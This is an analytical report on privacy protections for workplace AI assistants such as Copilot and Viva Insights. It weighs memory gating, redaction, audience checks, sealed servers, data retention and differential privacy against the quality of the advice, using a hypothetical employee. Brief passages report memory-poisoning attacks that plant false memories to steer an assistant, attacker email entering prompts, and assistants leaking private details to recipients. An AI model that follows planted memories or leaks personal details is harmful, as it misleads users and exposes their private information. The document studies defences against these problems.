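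The evidence also doesn't show how workers' behavior changes over time. Zhang and colleagues' study took each person only 12 to 15 minutes. Over several months, workers might get used to the assistant and stop checking its messages, or a single disclosure might put them off for good. The lower trust after missed warnings suggests the second, but doesn't show how long the distrust lasts. Workers might also begin with harmless questions and tell the assistant more as it proved helpful. Asking them only once would capture either the early caution or the later openness, but not the change.

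Maastricht University's *Information sheet ai:conomics* describes a project surveying staff at a company that has introduced Microsoft 365 Copilot. The surveys take place soon after the introduction and again about three and six months later. The company gives the researchers only a pseudonymous address for each person. The surveys could show whether views of the assistant change with use, but they still rely on what people report.

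To measure behaviour, researchers would also need to know who switched off the assistant's memory, deleted chats or stopped mentioning their health. The employer or Microsoft could supply some of this data, pooled to protect individuals. But staff would have to be told that their choices were being counted, and a worker who distrusted her employer might then leave the memory on to avoid standing out.

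## How much access can be taken away before the advice suffers?

To advise Karin well, an assistant needs to know that she is away on Thursday afternoons, that she is tired on Fridays and that Dana sends new files on Wednesday nights. Withholding only her doctor's name and the list of her medication would not make the advice worse.

Protections also differ in whom they keep information from. A protection that stops the assistant from telling Dana about the treatment may not stop a compliance officer from searching Karin's mailbox.

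### Counts instead of text

The simplest protection is to give a system telemetry and metadata but no content. For the parts of Viva Insights that serve managers and analysts, Microsoft stores email headers and similar metadata, but not message text or attachments. Somebody with access to this data could see that an employee wrote to HR, but not what the employee asked for.

No trial has compared telemetry with content, so the cost to the advice is unknown, but for Karin it would probably be high.

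Some settings remove less information. An older version of Viva Insights let employers replace subject lines with meaningless numbers, according to Microsoft's *Privacy considerations for Viva Insights*. That would hide "Dr Amsel" but still show that the appointment fills Thursday from 2 to 4 pm, which is what matters for planning her week.

Employers could also exclude any item whose subject line contained a listed word, but this worked less well. The software matched only whole words, so "acquisition" did not catch "Acquisitions are finalized". A list containing "medical" would also miss "Dr Amsel". A match removed the whole item from the analysis, which would make Karin's Thursday afternoon look free. The current version hides only the matching subject line, according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*.

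### Recalling less from memory

An assistant could also store everything but use a sensitive memory only when a task needs it. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HEAMS* by loading personal details about invented users into several memory systems, then having an assistant write messages to other people. The 729 tasks included 2,110 details that the recipient could properly learn and 1,914 that the recipient should not.

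One setup had no memory, and another put the stored text straight into the prompt. The rest searched a memory store and passed on what they found. They included three published systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2) and the team's prototype, MilaMem. The team ran MilaMem with and without a gate, a language model that checks each retrieved memory and withholds sensitive ones unless the task clearly needs them.

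| Setup | Helpful messages | Messages that leaked something | Helpful and leak-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 33.9% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| Everything in the prompt | 94.7% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 94.8% | 71.7% | 26.8% |
| Mem0 | 76.7% | 68.9% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 76.3% | 62.3% | 23.2% |
| MilaMem | 74.9% | 57.6% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the gate | 70.1% | 31.8% | 46.0% |

MilaMem with the gate produced the most messages that were both helpful and leak-free. With the gate added, 35 fewer messages out of 729 were helpful, and 188 fewer leaked. So most of the drop in helpful messages, from 95% to 70%, came from MilaMem's search, which left out many useful details even without the gate. A gate might do better on a system that finds more of those details, but the team didn't test one.

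The assistant with no memory beat every ungated system on the last measure. That measure counts a leak as ruining a message, which may be too strict or too lenient. Suppose a helpful message is worth 1 and a leak costs $c$. The value of a setup is then

$$V = H - cL$$

where $H$ is the share of helpful messages and $L$ the share that leaked. Putting everything in the prompt is best if $c$ is below about 0.66, and having no memory is best if it is above about 1.25. The gate wins only in between. Somebody who would lose far more from a leak than she would gain from a good draft should prefer an assistant that remembers nothing, at least when it writes to other people.

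When Karin asks for advice and only she reads the answer, no one else receives her information, so the leakage column doesn't apply. The gate might still make the advice worse, although HEAMS did not test advice. Her question about unfinished work is vague, and a model that withholds sensitive memories when in doubt could leave out the treatment that explains why the work is unfinished.

The tasks were also synthetic, and the team ran each setup once. GPT-4o mini judged the messages, and the team had not checked its scores against human ratings.

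An assistant that reads more does not always answer better. In another HEAMS test, on very long conversations, the setup that filled the prompt with recent history answered 31% of the questions correctly, while the systems that searched a memory store answered 44% to 59%.

The team also tested using a language model to check for false memories planted by attackers. These checks followed different rules from the gate's, blocking material that looked malicious rather than private details. Without checks, MilaMem resisted 40% of attempts to steer its answers this way. It resisted 89% with one check before storing a memory and another before recalling it.

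A privacy check can also be built into the model's prompt. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models list every flow of information that a message would create and judge each one before writing. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33% to 8%, and its helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. The model could already classify private details correctly 98% of the time when asked, but it didn't apply this ability while writing. The check produced a better trade-off than Fu and colleagues got by simply telling GPT-5 to be discreet.

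### Cleaning the prompt

Software can also minimise data just before the model reads it, by finding private details in the question and the retrieved passages and deleting them or replacing them with something vaguer. If it does this before the text leaves the company, the model provider never receives those details.

Experiments give different results on how much redaction reduces usefulness. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, redacted legal and medical texts and found that they scored about as well on usefulness as the originals. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered requests with and without redaction, and a judge model preferred the answer to the unredacted request in 78% of 50 cases with personal details and 80% of 50 cases with secrets. A different judge model preferred it in 75% of 20 cases. *LLM-Redactor* calls the loss modest, but if redaction did no harm, these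 figures would be near 50%. They measure how often the answer got worse, not by how much.

The task probably explains much of the disagreement. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that anonymising the input usually lowered performance. Scores collapsed on a test built on retrieved documents, where the questions often depended on names and other specifics, but most models improved on a test of truthfulness. A work assistant also answers from retrieved documents, so it is closer to the first case. The more capable models lost the most, which suggests that redaction could reduce performance more as models improve.

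The method used to remove personal details also affects how useful the text remains. In *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), existing tools that removed little kept the text useful but missed many personal details, and two of them caught only 56% and 65%. Deleting words aggressively caught 98% but damaged the text. Anonymising with a language model caught 99%, and a system answering questions from the resulting text still scored between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1.

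*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compared five levels of strictness in anonymizing text. The middle levels kept most of the text's usefulness while making it much harder for a model to infer personal attributes.

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) proposes a sensible rule for choosing what to clean. The software keeps a detail if the answer needs it exactly, replaces it if a general substitute would do, and removes it if it is irrelevant. For Karin's question about unfinished work, the rule might give this result.

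| Detail in Karin's accounts | Treatment | What the model would read |
|---|---|---|
| Thursdays, 2 to 4 pm | Keep | The same |
| "Dr Amsel" | Replace | "Fixed appointment" |
| Clinic's address and medication | Remove | Nothing |
| Request for a four-day week | Keep | The same |
| "During treatment" | Replace | "For personal reasons" |
| Complaint about Dana | Replace | "New files arrive on Wednesday night; questions about old ones on Friday" |
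| Tom's replies | Remove | Nothing |

The assistant could still advise her to ask for files on Mondays and for a smaller caseload. It could no longer suggest, say, a lighter Friday because of the treatment, unless she mentioned that she was tired. A reader could still guess a good deal from a weekly appointment and reduced hours. In *InferPriv*, removing the telltale words barely reduced correct guesses when the surrounding facts remained.

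Software can also anonymise the answer instead of the documents. *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (2026) compared the two on data that included real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. With ordinary anonymising methods, anonymising the answer preserved more quality and gave the best overall trade-off, although anonymising the documents protected privacy better. Anonymising the answer helps if the answer goes to Dana, but it doesn't keep Karin's mail from the model provider, because the model has already processed it.

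### Checking the audience before the search

Copilot's permission check asks whether Karin may open an item. It doesn't ask whether the people who will read the result may know what is in it. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a check that does. The system attaches to each remembered item $F$ the set of people present when it was recorded, $\text{Aud}(F)$. Before it builds a prompt, it works out who will see the reply, $V$, and admits the item only if

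$$V \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$$

Tom complained about Dana in a chat with Karin, so the system allows the complaint into the prompt when Karin asks a question alone. When the assistant is writing to Dana, who wasn't in that chat, the system leaves out both the complaint and the HR thread. The model can't mention the treatment, however poor its judgment, because that information isn't in the prompt. If the system can't tell who will see the response, it allows only public items.

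In 79 synthetic scenarios, the prompts included the permitted items and none of the forbidden ones. Liu says this follows from how the rule works and does not measure how well it resists attackers. He makes no claim about the quality of the answers.

The rule could make the assistant much less useful in an office, because people mostly write to colleagues to tell them something new, and the rule blocks anything from a conversation the colleague wasn't in. Karin's message about the late report should include the name of a customer who hasn't replied. The customer's emails went only to Karin, so the assistant couldn't use them, and she would have to type the name herself. Liu accepts this overblocking because loosening the rule would mean guessing who else knows a fact.

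The rule also works poorly for memories that combine several conversations, because such a summary has no single audience. Liu's system shows some of these summaries only to the owner.

If an attacker emails Karin, she is in the email's audience, so the rule lets the email into the prompts for her private questions. The rule keeps the planted text out of other people's conversations, but the text can still mislead her. The rule also doesn't protect a staff list that HR has saved where the whole company can open it, because everyone is in that list's audience.

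### On the device or in a sealed server

A model that runs on Karin's laptop can read her mail without sending it to an assistant vendor or a model provider, but it has to be a smaller model. None of the trials of coaching agents or Copilot compared a local model with a large one, so the loss in advice quality is unmeasured. In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, two of the smaller models passed on less than half of the details that the recipient needed. That is some reason for caution, though the simulations did not include a large commercial model for comparison. The laptop could also just redact the mail and leave the answer to a large model elsewhere, and the advice would then suffer only as much as it does from redaction.

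A sealed server is meant to give the same protection with a full-sized model. Special hardware keeps the company that operates the server from accessing the data while the model works on it. Before sending anything, Karin's device asks the server for signed proof of the software it is running, and refuses to send the data if the proof doesn't match. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, uses a related design.

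A sealed server should give answers as good as an ordinary server's, since the same model can read the same text. It costs more and may be slower, and users have to trust whoever made the hardware. The server also protects the data only while processing it. If the assistant saves the question and the reply in Karin's mailbox, anyone who can search the mailbox can read them. The model may still mention the treatment in a message to Dana.

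### Keeping data for less time

Short retention limits what a later search, lawsuit or break-in can find. How much the advice suffers depends on whether the assistant can get the deleted information again. In HEAMS, an assistant without memory answered 7% of one set of questions about earlier conversations, while those with memory answered 51% to 73%. But a work assistant that forgets its chats can still search the mailbox. It would mainly lose what Karin had told it in the chats, such as that she is exhausted on Fridays, and she could tell it again.

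Telemetry may not need a long history either. NES, which trains staff for Scotland's health service, tells employees that Viva Insights processes their data for a rolling 27 months while their account is active. The coach that Nepal and colleagues tested used one month of data, and most of its users were satisfied with how well its suggestions fitted them. Nobody has compared one month with 27, but the trial gives an employer little reason to keep the other 26 to improve the advice.

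Workers could also forbid the assistant to store certain topics. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information". Without enforcement, it could recall every forbidden fact. When a model screened each item before storage, it recalled at most 16% of them, but it also lost about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep. Each test item held a single fact, whereas real emails mix several. Because the screen keeps or drops whole items, an email mentioning both Karin's treatment and her new working hours would be either stored with the treatment or dropped along with the hours.

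Asking the assistant to forget something afterwards worked poorly. MilaMem carried out 47% of such requests and Letta 19%, while the other systems carried out none, partly because the test's connection to some of them did not support deletion. Even when MilaMem forgets an item, it only hides it from its search and keeps the original in a log. A worker who relies on deletion needs a button that erases the record and a way to check that the record is gone.

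### Adding noise to team figures

Managers' reports need a different protection, because a team average can reveal one person's figure. Suppose Dana sees that her team of five averaged 5 hours of after-hours work last week, or 25 hours in total. If she knows that everyone except Karin worked 10 of those hours between them, she can work out that Karin worked 15.

Differential privacy prevents this exact calculation by adding random noise to the average. A reporting method $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible reports $S$,

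$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In other words, no report may be much more likely because of what one person did. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change one person could make. Suppose the system counts at most 20 after-hours hours per person, so that somebody who works 25 counts as 20. Changing one person's figure from 0 to 20 moves the average of $n$ people by $20/n$. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides, with scale

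$$b = \frac{20}{n\varepsilon}$$

The scale is also the average size of the error. The chance of an error larger than $t$ times the scale is $e^{-t}$, so 95% of errors are smaller than about three times the scale.

| Team size, with $\varepsilon = 1$ | Average error | 95% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 50 | 0.4 hours | 1.2 hours |

For the team of 50, the average is still useful. For Dana's team of five, a true average of 5 hours could easily appear as 1 or 9, or even as a negative number. If she used the noisy average to work out Karin's hours, the error would be five times larger, about 20 hours on average, as wide as the whole range. A larger team makes the report more accurate without weakening Karin's privacy.

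The protection limits what Dana can learn. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Karin worked 0 or 20 hours outside the normal workday. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one report can multiply the odds by at most $e$, about 2.7, so it can raise her confidence in either possibility from 50% to no more than 73%. But the parameters add up across reports. Four weekly reports with fresh noise have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 4, which raises the limit to 98%. A system that reports every week therefore has to add more noise to each report or accept a weaker guarantee.

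This method is no use for advice to Karin herself, because noise large enough to hide her hours would also hide them from the assistant.

### Can a manager "never" identify anyone?

Microsoft says individuals "can never be identified" in managers' reports because of differential privacy. Taken literally, no differentially private system can promise that. The method limits how much a report can change the odds of identifying someone, and how tight that limit is depends on $\varepsilon$.

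Microsoft's explanation of its method gives no value for $\varepsilon$. Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* includes the feature, under its older name Workplace Analytics, among those with no published parameters. Microsoft has published values for other products, including 0.2 for statistics on American broadband coverage and 1.672 for app usage data that it collects from Windows every six hours. The values in Ted's list vary widely. Apple uses up to 16 a day for some features, and an $\varepsilon$ of 16 would allow one report to multiply the odds by almost nine million. Without Microsoft's value, nobody outside the company can tell whether the protection for managers' reports is strong or negligible.

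A notice to administrators offers a clue. In 2024 Microsoft changed its reports for leaders to round durations over an hour to the nearest 30 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Changes to Viva Insights metrics and default report pages for leaders* (2024). Rounding to half an hour makes little sense if the average error is 4 hours. To bring the error down to half an hour for a team of five, with the same limit of 20 hours, $\varepsilon$ would have to be

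$$\varepsilon = \frac{20}{5 \times 0.5} = 8$$

and one report could then take Dana from 50% to 99.97%. This is a calculation about a hypothetical report, not evidence of what Microsoft does. If the limit were 5 hours per person, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 would be enough, and most leaders' groups are probably larger than five. The notice doesn't mention noise at all.

Microsoft also protects people by refusing to report on small groups, but the minimum size it gives varies. It says on one page that a manager needs nine direct reports, and on another that administrators can set the minimum group size as low as five. In *Viva Insights Privacy Policies*, an answer on Microsoft's forum, Sanjanaa_Ellur (2021) warned that averages of fewer than ten people might reveal something about individuals, for example when the average changes while a colleague is on holiday. Adding enough noise to the averages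 is the right defence against that comparison.

Dana could still draw conclusions about the whole team even with perfect noise. If 50 people average 18 hours out of a possible 20, she can be fairly sure that Karin works late, whether or not Karin's data is included. That isn't a breach under differential privacy, because Karin could not have prevented it by staying out of the dataset.

Microsoft's explanation also contains a more careful claim, that no manager can conclude anything specific about an individual "with confidence". That would be defensible with a small published $\varepsilon$, but saying "never" would not be.

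### What the employer can undo

Microsoft's promise covers reports for managers, but the employer can also appoint analysts, who can get tables with one row per person. Microsoft replaces the email addresses in these tables with pseudonyms, but the rows may also carry information the employer has uploaded, such as job title or location. If only one claims handler in Karin's office works four days a week, a pseudonym will not hide her. According to Sanjanaa_Ellur, names also appear if the company uploads them.

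Workers may be able to keep their behaviour out of these rows, but only if an administrator has turned on the opt-out. Opting out doesn't remove them from team averages or apply to data on their Copilot use, which analysts can still see for each person.

Since November 2025, Microsoft has turned off the analysis of working patterns by default for new customers, according to its *Viva Insights web app* (2025). This is an improvement because many companies never change a default, but an administrator can turn the analysis on for the whole company at any time. According to Microsoft's *Data-protection considerations summary*, written for the older version of the product, the employer decides whether, how and why the product uses personal data, and Microsoft carries out those decisions.

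The other protections have similar gaps.

| Protection | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|
| Cleaned prompts | Read the original emails |
| Gated memory | Search the stored notes, or change the gate's rules |
| Audience check | Search the mailbox with an administrator's tools |
| Model on the device | Monitor a laptop that it manages |
| Sealed server | Read the copies saved afterwards |
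| Short retention | Choose a longer period, or place a legal hold |
| Noise in team figures | Let analysts query individual rows |

These protections work against colleagues, outsiders and sometimes the vendor, but they protect workers from the employer only to the extent that the employer leaves them on. Asking the worker before the assistant shares something sensitive has the same limit, because it controls what the assistant sends, not what the company can look up.

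Only a private layer that the employer cannot open would change this. The closest Microsoft feature is the personal part of Viva Insights. Microsoft computes and stores these personal figures in the worker's own mailbox, and says that nobody else can see them unless she shares them. But compliance staff can still search that mailbox, including the emails and calendar entries behind the figures.

A stronger version would encrypt Karin's chats with the assistant under a key that only she holds, and process them on her device or in a sealed server. The advice would not suffer, since the assistant could read as much as before. But her employer could no longer check whether she had pasted in customers' medical records, or produce the chats if a court demanded them, and some companies are legally required to keep such chats.

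A narrower layer could reduce that drawback. Karin's email and Teams messages would stay searchable, so an investigator could still find out whether Dana had bullied her. Only her conversations with the assistant would be sealed, and the employer would see how often she used it but not what she asked. She could then mention the treatment without creating a new record for the company to find. Her original thread with HR would remain where it is.
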